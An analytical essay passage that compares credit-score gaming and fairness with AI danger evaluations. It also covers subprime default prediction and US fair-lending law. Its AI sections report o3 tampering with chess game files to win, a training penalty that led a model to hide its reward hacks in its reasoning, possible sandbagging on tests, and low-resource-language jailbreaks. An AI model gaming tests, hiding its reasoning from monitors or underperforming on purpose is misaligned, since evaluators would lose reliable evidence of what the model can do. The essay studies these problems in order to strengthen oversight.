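With the cutoff at 657, the lender does as well as if nobody gamed the score, but every good customer with a true score from 608 to 656 has to buy points to get a loan she already deserved. Milli and colleagues defined the social burden as the average amount that people who would repay must spend to qualify. They proved that this burden always rises when a scorer makes its decisions more accurate by raising the cutoff against gaming.

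Five applicants who would all repay might have true scores of 610, 625, 640, 660 and 700. At a cutoff of 608, none of them has to spend anything to qualify. At 657, the first three need to spend $940, $640 and $340, so the average for the five is $384. At 630, the average falls to $100, but the lender also takes on some borrowers whose odds of repaying are about 15 to 1. Milli and colleagues argue that scorers should usually choose somewhere between the two extremes, whereas earlier work had considered only the scorer's accuracy.

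The burden can also fall unevenly. Imagine a second group of five good payers with lower scores of 610, 612, 620, 640 and 660. Raising the cutoff from 608 to 657 costs them an average of $584 each, $200 more than the first group. At 608, neither group paid anything. Milli and colleagues proved that the burden can fall disproportionately on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the scorer becomes more accurate. They illustrated both results with FICO data.

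A later analysis of FICO data, *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022), found higher costs for African-American borrowers even under rules that met standard measures of fairness. Both analyses use assumed costs, not observations of what borrowers spend. Milli and colleagues also concede that real people are unlikely to calculate their best response as the model assumes. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than any dollar estimate of its size.

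### Why a developer wants high scores and low ones

A borrower wants a high score from everyone, but an AI developer wants high scores on the benchmarks it advertises and low ones on tests that could bring safeguards or delay a release. The two kinds of test can measure much the same ability, since a model that finds software flaws is useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them. The developer therefore has a reason to get the best performance it can from its model on the advertised benchmarks and to accept a mediocre one on the danger tests. Banks that estimate their own risk for regulators face a similar temptation.

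Gaming is also easier for the developer. A borrower has to spend money to move her score, while a developer can lower a danger score by doing less work, with fewer attempts, simpler tools and no special training for the task. In Hardt and colleagues' terms, the cost of changing the score is negative, so the developer always gains by gaming the test unless doing so has consequences outside it, such as legal penalties or damage to the company's reputation. A developer can resist this incentive, as OpenAI did when it took the stricter reading of Astra's cybersecurity results.

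Small differences in effort can produce large differences in score. Suppose a model succeeds at each task in a set on 10% of its attempts. It scores about 10% with one attempt per task, but about 65% with ten attempts if any success earns credit. If the threshold is 50%, the number of attempts decides the result. The right number of attempts depends on the threat. Ten attempts are realistic for a hacker who can see at once whether a break-in worked, but less so for a novice who cannot tell a good laboratory protocol from a bad one.

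The elicitation gap is the difference between the score testers obtain and the best performance that somebody could get from the model. Developers sometimes admit that they don't know how large it is. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) used three sets of tests to argue that its model had only weak abilities to deceive people on complex tasks, but added a caveat that weakens the argument considerably: "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities."

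An evaluator might copy the lenders and move the cutoff. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a fully elicited score of 60%, and careless testing can lower the reported score by 10 points, so the evaluator lowers the threshold to 50%. Two developers have identical models whose true score is 55%. The thorough developer reports 55% and has to add safeguards the model doesn't need, while the careless one reports 45% and adds none. In the lending example, the stricter cutoff hurt all the good customers near it, but here it burdens only the thorough developer. A stricter threshold is therefore a poor answer to weak elicitation, because it rewards careless testing.

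### Leaked answers and rigged wins

Leaked test questions push scores up. A model that saw the questions in training gets credit for somebody else's work, much like a borrower who piggybacks on another person's credit history. OpenAI suspected that this had inflated Astra's perfect score on old browser flaws, and Anthropic's pilot report also considers whether contaminated test data could have distorted its conclusions.

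An inflated score on a danger test overstates how dangerous a model is, but it can also make a newer model look safer than it is. This can happen when a developer clears a new model by comparing it with an older one that it already considers safe. Suppose the older model can solve half the problems of the kind in a 100-question test, but saw 20 of the questions in training. It gets those 20 right and half of the other 80, for a score of 60. A new model that saw none of the questions and can solve 58% of such problems scores 58. The new model is more capable but looks weaker, so the developer may release it without further tests.

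A model can also earn a score by interfering with the test. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research told AI models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game's files in 88% of its runs. Some of these attempts succeeded, but o3 never won by playing. An older model, o1-preview, tried to tamper in 36% of 123 runs. Someone who saw only the wins would have concluded that o3 could beat one of the strongest chess programs in the world.

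Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task through a shortcut its designers did not intend. Newer models seem to do it less. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported in December that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is encouraging as long as the remaining cheating is as easy to detect as before.

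### The penalty that made cheating quieter

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of cheating. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

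According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common while talk of hacking declined. If hacks rose at the same rate, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a great improvement while cheating increased.

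Google also did a similar run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate throughout. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention fewer hacks in the other run. The experiment was small and not part of any model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Even at the end of the run where the penalty applied to the reasoning, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so its reasoning was less informative than before but still useful.

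A borrower who rents an account knows what she is doing, but nobody in this case set out to deceive anyone. Google's training process favored whatever avoided the penalty. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The drawback of this policy is that the developer has to leave visible signs of bad behavior alone to keep seeing them.

### Failing on purpose

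The same written reasoning is one of the few places where sandbagging by a model might show. Refusals are easy to spot, so OpenAI could allow for Astra's refusals in biology by counting them as correct answers. OpenAI could not make a similar correction if a model gave wrong answers on purpose, because deliberate mistakes look just like honest ones. Its upper bound on ability therefore holds only if the model was trying to answer correctly.

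Statistics can reveal crude sandbagging. On 100 questions with four options each, pure guessing gets about 25 right. A score of only 10 would almost certainly mean that the model could identify many of the correct answers and was avoiding them. This check would miss a model that held its score to 40 when it could have reached 80, because 40 is still above chance.

A model can sandbag only during tests if it recognizes that it is being tested. Borrowers also know that lenders are watching them, but a borrower can build a ten-year record of reliability only by paying her bills for ten years, which makes her reliable in fact, whereas a model only has to change its behavior during the test. Recognizing a test can also distort the result in the other direction, since a model that thinks a scenario is a game may do things it would not do if the consequences were real.

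Developers now examine this directly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on test recognition and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of biological, chemical and nuclear risks. In its pilot report, Anthropic tested whether its model could sandbag research tasks, and also asked whether deception might have distorted the tests themselves. Part of its answer was that the model had limited ability to reason subtly about evaluation. That argument depends on another low score, and it weakens as models become more capable.

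Tests for such abilities can also come after a model's release. Cheng noted in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures such control did not exist yet.

### Which defenses carry over

Scoring companies keep their formulas confidential partly to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this works for long, because details leak and outsiders can infer a rule from the decisions it produces. Piggybacking supports their doubt, since its customers did not need FICO's formula. They needed to know only that old accounts in good standing help a score, and this was widely known.

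Secrecy works better for AI tests, where the questions are hidden, because a model cannot have memorized a problem that its developer never had. Replacing the questions regularly has a similar effect, as with OpenAI's second browser test for Astra. But new questions are scarce. That test had only 20 flaws, so each one counted for five percentage points. Scores on a new set are also hard to compare with scores on an old one. Secrecy also does not prevent weak elicitation, because a developer that runs the test itself can make as little effort as it likes to draw out the model's abilities on questions that no one else has seen.

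Another defense is to rely on evidence that is hard to fake. FICO did this when it reduced the weight of authorized-user accounts, which made the borrower's own payment record count for more. The closest equivalent for AI is a long, realistic task. When Astra broke into a real browser as OpenAI's experts watched, there was little doubt that it had the ability.

But this defense protects against only one of the two errors. Success at a hard task is difficult to fake if the testers check how the model achieved it, as the chess experiment shows they must, but a model can deliberately fail any task, however realistic. This hardly matters to lenders, because few applicants want to look worse than they are. In AI safety, a model that scores low is excused from further tests, and making the test harder or more realistic does not make a low score more trustworthy.

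The remaining option is to set standards for the effort behind a low score. These could require a developer to state how many attempts it allowed, which tools the model had, whether it trained the model for the task, and how much it spent. A simple minimum would be to test for dangerous abilities with at least as much effort as the developer puts into the results it advertises. This would not close the elicitation gap, because attackers may find methods the developer did not think of, but it would remove the easiest way to get a low score.

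Somebody has to check such a standard. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies the risk of an audit as a factor that models of gaming have neglected. In the lending example, if faking points carried a 10% chance of an audit that would cost the applicant $5,000, the expected cost of cheating would rise by $500, and applicants would find it worthwhile to fake at most 24 points instead of 49. An auditor with access to the AI model could rerun a sample of the danger tests with better tools and more attempts. If the auditor's scores were much higher than the developer's, the developer would have to explain why.

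## Why the same score can mean different risks in different groups

A score that nobody has gamed can still mislead about particular groups. It may be less accurate for one group than for another, because it puts the risk too high or too low or contains more random error. Or it may be right about the risk in every group and still lead a lender to refuse far more good payers in one group than in another. These problems have different remedies, though people often call both of them bias. Better data can make a score more accurate, but unequal errors follow from arithmetic whenever an imperfect score is applied to groups that default at different rates.

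### Borrowers who do better or worse than their scores

US law generally forbids lenders from asking about race on applications for anything except a mortgage, so for decades hardly anyone could check whether a score meant the same thing for different groups. Congress ordered a study in 2003, and the Federal Reserve Board published its report in 2007. The Board built its own scoring model from a set of credit files and matched those files with Social Security records of race, ethnicity and sex. It then compared its own score and two commercial ones with how people later paid their debts.

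Within every group, borrowers with higher scores were less likely to fall seriously behind. But the risk at a given score varied between groups. Black borrowers, single people and residents of low-income neighborhoods fell behind more often than other people with similar scores, while Asian borrowers, married people and recent immigrants did so less often. These differences remained after the Board allowed for location, other personal characteristics and a rough estimate of income.

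The Board had no data on wealth or employment history, so it could not fully explain the gaps. For example, two people with identical payment records may have very different savings, and the one with less saved is more likely to miss payments after losing a job.

The Board had a better explanation for recent immigrants. Their American credit files are short, like those of young adults, who tend to repay less reliably. A 45-year-old engineer who has just arrived from India therefore gets a score much like that of a 22-year-old with a first credit card. The Board suggested collecting records of rent and utility payments, and credit histories from immigrants' home countries.

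The Board also tested whether any facts in its model served as proxies for race or age. It re-estimated the model using people of only one race. Within such a group, a fact that merely indicates race cannot help predict repayment, so it should lose its weight. Scores hardly changed, which is good evidence against a hidden racial proxy in that model. When the Board did the same for age, older people's scores rose, while those of younger people and recent immigrants fell. It traced the change to the length of people's credit histories. Correcting for age would therefore have made the score less accurate for recent immigrants, who already repaid better than their scores implied.

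### Thin files

Even when a score accurately reflects a group's average risk, it may poorly separate the group's higher-risk members from its lower-risk ones. This often happens with people who have thin files, meaning credit records with few accounts or a short history.

Suppose two groups each have 200 applicants, 100 with a 2% chance of default and 100 with an 18% chance. The people in one group have long credit records, and the score sorts all of them correctly into "safe" and "risky". The people in the other have thin files, and the score sorts only 75 out of every 100 correctly. Their "safe" category then contains 75 safe borrowers and 25 risky ones, with an average risk of 6%, and their "risky" category averages 14%. A lender that accepts risks of up to 5% approves 100 people with long records and nobody with a thin file, though the two groups are equally creditworthy. If it accepts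 risks of up to 8%, it approves 100 people in each group, but 25 of those with thin files have an 18% chance of default.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this problem in the US mortgage market. They linked TransUnion credit records for 50 million people to property deeds, lender data, and a marketing database that included race and income. They judged the accuracy of VantageScore 3.0 by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who repays has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter. The AUC was 7% lower for minority mortgage applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income applicants.

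To include people whom lenders had turned down, Blattner and Nelson looked at how rejected applicants paid other debts, such as car loans. They also estimated the gap a second way. Just before regulators examine how well banks serve their whole community, banks approve more mortgages, and the additional borrowers are people the banks would otherwise have narrowly refused. How those borrowers repay indicates how much lenders can learn from the information they have. By this method, the random error in scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others, and the gaps in AUC were 5% for minority applicants and 10% for low-income ones. The two methods rely on different assumptions, so their rough agreement makes the finding more credible.

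Blattner and Nelson tried to narrow the gap by training separate models for each group, then by giving disadvantaged groups more weight in a shared model. Neither method helped much, even when they used machine learning on hundreds of facts from each credit file. Differences in the files, such as how many loans they covered and for how long, explained about half of the gap. Most of the rest was among people with no record of default, and its causes are less clear.

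In a simulation, giving everyone equally precise scores cut the gap in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people who had been refused even though lending to them made economic sense. Imprecision also perpetuates itself, because someone who can't get a loan can't build the record that would make their next score more precise.

### The arithmetic of unequal errors

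Suppose a credit score has only two levels and is calibrated for two groups. In both groups, 5% of people at one level and 40% of people at the other would default if given a loan. Overall, 10% of Group A and 20% of Group B would default. The lender refuses everyone at the 40% level.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 700 | 700 |
| Rated at 5% | 600, of whom 30 default | 400, of whom 20 default |
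| Rated at 40% | 100, of whom 40 default | 300, of whom 120 default |
| Good payers the lender refuses | 60 of 630 (9.5%) | 180 of 560 (32%) |
| Defaulters the lender approves | 30 of 70 (43%) | 20 of 140 (14%) |

A good payer in Group B is more than three times as likely to be refused as one in Group A, because more of Group B is at the 40% level, where 60% of people would have repaid. The lender used the same rule for both groups and made no mistake about anyone's risk.

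Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in 2016 why a lender cannot simply adjust its way out of this. Her formula, put in terms of lending, is

share of good payers refused = d / (1 − d) × (1 − p) / p × c

where d is the group's default rate, p is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, and c is the share of defaulters whom the lender refuses. For Group A this gives 0.111 × 1.5 × 0.571, or 9.5%, and for Group B it gives 0.25 × 1.5 × 0.857, or 32%. If p is the same for both groups and d is different, then the refusal rate for good payers and the refusal rate for defaulters cannot both be equal, unless the lender refuses no good payers at all.

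Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result the same year for scores with any number of levels. A calibrated score can give good payers the same average rating in both groups, and also give defaulters the same average rating in both groups, only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same default rate. In the example, good payers have an average stated risk of 8.3% in Group A and 16.3% in Group B.

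The lender could equalize one of the error rates by treating the groups differently. To refuse only 9.5% of the good payers in Group B, it would have to approve about 211 of the 300 people in that group rated at 40%. About 84 of them would default, and the share of Group B's defaulters who get loans would rise from 14% to 75%. The lender would still refuse everyone in Group A with the same rating.

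Both proofs came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that the score wrongly flagged black defendants much more often than white ones. Its developer answered that a high score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both ideas of fairness are reasonable, but the proofs show that an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both when the groups reoffend at different rates. A more accurate score can reduce the number of people harmed, but choosing between the remaining errors requires a moral or political judgment.

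### Banned inputs and the effects test

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars US lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race, religion, sex, national origin, marital status and age. A scoring model therefore cannot use these facts as inputs, except for age, which it may use as long as applicants aged 62 or over get no negative points for it.

This ban prevents the most direct kind of discrimination, and Blattner and Nelson found that adding the banned facts would improve predictions only slightly. But the ban does nothing about thin files, and it cannot equalize errors between groups with different default rates. It can also preserve a calibration error, because the lender may not correct a score using the fact that would reveal the error.

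The effects test, also called disparate impact, came from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and testing requirements excluded black workers and had not been shown to measure ability to do the job. A federal rule called Regulation B applied the test to credit from 1977. Even a neutral lending practice could then be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less harmful means.

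In 2007 the Federal Reserve Board thought a statistically sound scoring model would probably meet the business need. That made the search for a less discriminatory model the important part of the test. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of black applicants, and 3% of approved borrowers default. If changing the model's weights would raise black approvals to 46%, lower white approvals to 59% and leave defaults at 3%, the lender would have trouble defending the original model.

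The Board's work on age is an example of such a search. Dropping the length of credit history from its model would have lost useful information. Keeping it, but using the weight from the age-neutral version, removed the age effect with less loss of accuracy. That alternative also lowered the scores of recent immigrants, so a model that is less discriminatory by one measure may be worse by another. If Blattner and Nelson are right that the main obstacle is the data, a lender that tries hundreds of models on the same thin files will find only modest improvements.

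### The end of the federal test

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is now responsible for Regulation B, removed the effects test in a rule published on April 22, 2026 and effective July 21. The regulation now says that the act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". A neutral criterion can still be illegal if a lender designed or used it as a proxy to favor or disadvantage a protected group, but somebody has to prove that intention.

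The bureau mainly argued that the regulation had to match the statute's wording, and that this mattered more than the disruption to people who had relied on the old rule. It was also carrying out a 2025 executive order. According to the order, fear of disparate-impact claims pushes businesses into balancing their decisions by race.

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy group, makes the opposing case in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Congressional reports from the 1970s said that the effects test should apply to credit. The Justice Department and seven other federal agencies and departments endorsed that reading in 1994, and Congress amended the law several times without rejecting the reading. NCLC also argues that the act's wording resembles language that the Supreme Court had read to cover discriminatory effects.

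The historical argument is strong, but the argument from wording is weaker. When the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it looked for language about the consequences of an action as well as the motive. The housing law has such language in its ban on sellers and landlords acting to "otherwise make unavailable" a home on grounds such as race. The credit law has no equally clear phrase. A court could side with the advocates if it gives most weight to legislative history, or with the bureau if it looks mainly at the text. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule, arguing in part that the bureau failed to respond properly to more than 60,000 public comments.

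Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Disparate-impact claims over credit cards and car loans now depend mostly on state law, which is comparatively strong in states such as California, Massachusetts and New York. A lender in a state with weaker law has less reason to look for a fairer model.

### One AI score, several kinds of model and user

In AI testing, the equivalent groups are model families, the languages people use with the models, the tools attached to them and the types of user. A developer can compare these groups more easily than a lender can compare groups of borrowers, because the developer is free to record which group each result comes from and can repeat a test as often as it can afford.

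A model may refuse a harmful request in one language and answer it in another. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested 520 harmful requests in English and in languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but an attacker who tried several of the other languages got harmful answers to 79% of the requests. These figures are weak evidence about today's models, but they show how an average can mislead. If a model answers 1% of forbidden questions in English and 50% in Zulu, and a test is 95% English and 5% Zulu, the overall rate is about 3.5%. That would have met xAI's former limit of 1 in 20, even though an attacker with translation software could get answers to half of the questions.

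Averages can also hide who benefits from a model. In the biology trial imagined earlier, 10 of 50 people succeeded without the model and 20 of 50 succeeded with it. Suppose each group included 20 people who had studied some biology and 30 complete beginners. Among those who had studied biology, 8 succeeded without the model and 18 with it. Among the beginners, 2 succeeded in either case. The overall success rate doubled even though the model did nothing for beginners, which would matter a great deal for a threshold written about novices.

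Tools and training can make progress look faster on one test than on another. The research organization Epoch AI found that improvement had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test that models take without external tools. Developers have recently put less effort into training models to work without tools, which may explain the difference. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data on WeirdML and could have missed a change.

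The models that score highest on a combined index can also fall short at particular jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Naam (2026), estimates the size of this kind of gap. It compares the length of task that benchmark scores imply models should complete 80% of the time with records of work inside two companies. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those in Google's. These ratios are rough because they depend on converting one kind of score into another and on company records that nobody collected for this purpose. But even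 if they were several times too high, the benchmark would be a poor guide to everyday research.

### How a near-perfect score hides unreliable models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can score almost perfectly on a test and still answer inconsistently. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants.

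The difference was much larger for other models. Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all scored between 98.5% and 100% when measured by whether they could get a family of questions right at least once. By the stricter standard of consistency, they ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Judged only by the lenient score, the models would have seemed nearly identical.

Two models can have the same score for different reasons. Suppose both get 97% on a single try, but the first always fails the same 3% of questions, while the second has a 3% chance of failing any question. If each gets four tries at every question, the first model answers 97% of the questions correctly all four times, and the second only about 89%. But the second model gets almost every question right at least once.

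Which model is more dangerous depends on the use. A hacker with many tries would prefer the erratic model, but a 20-step laboratory procedure requires consistency, because even if each step works 97% of the time, all 20 will succeed only 54% of the time. A single success rate therefore cannot measure the danger in both cases.

Humanity's First Exam tests easy tasks, not dangerous abilities. It probably exaggerates how often models fail at such tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five selected models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had gotten wrong. A model built differently might do well partly because the questions were chosen for other models' weaknesses, much as a credit score based on long-established American borrowers is a poor fit for someone who has just moved to the country.

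### Thin files at the top of the scale

Credit scores tend to be least precise for people with short credit records, many of whom are young or poor. AI capability scores tend to have the same problem with the most capable models, because testers have few tasks hard enough to challenge them.

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, discusses its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the tests contained few very long tasks and that the best models could already complete nearly all the tasks. A developer that had promised to strengthen its safeguards at 24 hours could not have known from this estimate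 whether the model was well short of the threshold or far past it.

METR published new results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had included longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a week, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. But most of the human times were estimates, since paying people to spend weeks on test tasks is expensive.

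The same models did much worse when success depended on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also trailed people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks were few, so they are weak evidence about how quickly models are improving. Still, they show that a model with a week-long time horizon cannot necessarily do everything a person could do in a week.

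The units of the time-horizon scale are also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule that responded to every tenfold increase would respond to very different amounts of progress.

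The overall trend in METR's time horizons is more dependable than any one model's score. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual time horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis took account of people who had tried a task and failed. METR's original method had counted only successful human attempts, much as a bank might judge all its applicants from the records of those it approved. Counting only successes is acceptable for forecasting the field as a whole, but less so for setting a capability threshold, which applies to one model at a time.

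### A false alarm does not wrong a model

Capability scores for AI models have almost the same accuracy problems as credit scores. A score can misstate the risk for some kinds of model, and it can be too noisy to tell two models apart. In lending, unequal errors are also a moral problem, since a good payer who can't get a mortgage because people with similar files default has lost something important through no fault of her own. This objection doesn't apply to AI models, because placing a harmless model behind strict safeguards does it no injustice.

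False alarms still harm people, since the developer loses sales and a biologist may find that the model refuses a legitimate question. A company might fairly object to a regulator's test that consistently overstated the danger of the company's models and understated the danger of a competitor's. That objection is about accuracy and equal treatment of businesses, and meeting it does not require harmless models from every developer to face the same rate of false alarms.

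The same arithmetic applies to AI models, and for safety the misses matter most. In the lending example, the score missed 43% of the defaulters in the group where default was less common, but only 14% in the other group. If dangerous models are rarer in one family than in another, a calibrated test with a single cutoff can miss a larger share of the dangerous models in the family where they are rarer. That family's good average record would then be a poor reason to test it less thoroughly.

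Unlike lenders, evaluators can legally take the group into account openly. They can set a lower cutoff for models that tend to do better with tools than the basic test suggests, or require a separate result for each major language and base the decision on the worst one. This would cause more false alarms, which may be worth accepting to avoid missing a model that could help somebody make a weapon. But setting a separate cutoff requires enough evidence about each group. Blattner and Nelson gained little from building separate models on the same thin credit files, and evaluators are likely to gain little from a more elaborate index built on the same few hard tasks. They would learn more from adding tasks that the best models sometimes fail.

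## Whether a score can be checked against what later happens

Lenders can find and correct errors in a credit score because borrowers eventually repay or default. The Federal Reserve had to look at repayment records to learn which groups did better or worse than their scores predicted. Evaluators have no such record to show whether an AI test predicts catastrophe, so they have to use substitutes.

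### Expected and actual defaults

A lender fits its model to past loans, scores new applicants with it, and waits, often for two years. It then adds up the predicted chances of default on the loans it made, which gives the number of defaults it should have expected, and compares this with the number that occurred. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, express the gap as a percentage:

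error = 100 × (expected defaults − actual defaults) / actual defaults

If a bank makes 1,000 loans, each with a predicted 5% risk of default, it expects 50 defaults. If 80 borrowers default, the prediction was 37.5% below the actual number. The bank can then rebuild the model using the newer loans. International banking rules require lenders to compare predicted and actual defaults when they use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold.

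The procedure is slow. A model that predicts default within 24 months cannot use the full outcome of any loan less than two years old, so even a newly rebuilt model reflects the borrowers and lenders of a few years ago.

### The applicants a bank turned away

The comparison also covers only people who got a loan. Suppose 1,000 applicants all score 610. The bank's loan officers approve 700 and refuse the other 300 because of something that isn't in the credit file, such as an employer about to close. Of the 700, 35 (5%) default. If the bank had lent to the other 300, 60 (20%) would have defaulted. The bank's records show a risk of 5% at a score of 610, but the risk for everyone with that score is 9.5%.

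The 5% figure is correct as long as the officers keep doing their job. If the bank replaces them with a rule that approves everyone who scores 610, its default rate will nearly double, and the bank can't predict this from its past data.

Blattner and Nelson filled part of the gap with refused applicants' records on other debts, but someone may keep up with a small car loan and still default on a mortgage. A bank could learn more by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, though this would be expensive. If it earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default, as in the earlier example, lending to 500 people with a 20% risk of default would cost it $360,000.

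### How subprime lenders stopped looking

The American subprime mortgage market went through something like the change from loan officers to an automatic rule. Lenders securitized, or sold to investors, about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied how this growth in securitization affected default predictions, using about 2.9 million securitized loans to home buyers from 1997 to 2006.

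In their explanation, a lender could give investors "hard" information, such as the borrower's FICO score and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the size of the loan as a share of the home's price. It could not credibly pass on "soft" information, such as a loan officer's suspicion that the borrower would soon lose her job or that an appraiser had inflated the value of the house. Investors therefore paid the same for two loans that looked alike on paper. A lender that kept its loans had a good reason to pay an officer to investigate, but if it sold them, somebody else would get the benefit.

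Soft information isn't recorded in the data, so Rajan and colleagues looked at interest rates for signs that lenders had stopped using it. In 1997, FICO scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only about 3% of the variation in rates among borrowers, which left much room for a loan officer's judgment. By 2006 they explained 50%. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) write that lenders had come to set rates using only the information they reported to investors.

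In their main test, Rajan and colleagues did what a careful modeler would have done at the time. They fitted a logistic regression to 267,511 loans made from 1997 to 2000, with the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and amount of paperwork as inputs. They then used it to predict defaults within two years on loans made from 2001 onward.

| Year of loan | Predicted to default | Defaulted | Shortfall in percentage points |
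|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The default rate doubled between 2001 and 2006, even though the model predicted that loans made in 2006 would be safer than those made in 2001. The average FICO score of subprime borrowers rose from 611 to 636 over those years, so anyone relying on hard information would have thought the market was improving.

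The model was furthest off for borrowers with low credit scores, high loan-to-value ratios and little documentation of income or assets, for whom an officer's inquiries had mattered most. Rajan and colleagues also refitted the model every year, as a bank would, with separate versions for loans with full paperwork and loans with limited paperwork. For loans made in 2001, the shortfalls were about the same in both groups. For 2006 loans, the shortfall was 9.8 points with full paperwork and 20.1 points with limited paperwork.

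Falling house prices are the obvious alternative explanation. When Rajan and colleagues added the later change in house prices, which no forecaster could have known, to the yearly refitted model, the shortfall fell from 15.1 points to 6.1 for 2006 loans and from 8.3 to 4.9 for 2005 loans. House prices explain roughly half of the error in those two years, but they don't explain the errors for loans made from 2001 to 2004, when prices were still rising. Rajan and colleagues also checked the model on low-paperwork loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization took off, and its default predictions were off by less than one point.

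Kiefer and Mayock doubt that securitization fully explains why such predictions fail. They used millions of mortgages of all kinds made from 2004 to 2016, trained a model on each year's loans, and tested it on loans from each of the other years. Predictions were often far off even for loans made after 2008, when the kind of securitization that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost vanished. A more flexible machine-learning method also failed, as did models given later house prices, interest rates and unemployment. Kiefer and Mayock think the link between what a lender knows when making a loan and what later happens to the household changes over time.

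Both explanations can be right. General economic change does not easily explain the gap between loans with full and limited paperwork, since the two kinds were concentrated in largely the same places. But Kiefer and Mayock show that a model can fail even when nobody neglects soft information. Training on loans from good and bad years together made the logistic models more stable but did little for the machine-learning method.

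### What a quiet record proves

Subprime lenders learned within two years that their predictions were badly wrong. For dangerous AI capabilities, the predicted outcome is an event such as an engineered epidemic or a crippling attack on a power grid, and no AI model has yet caused one. It is natural to take some comfort from that, and it is possible to calculate how much comfort is justified.

Suppose each of n independent trials has the same chance p of ending in catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

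upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n

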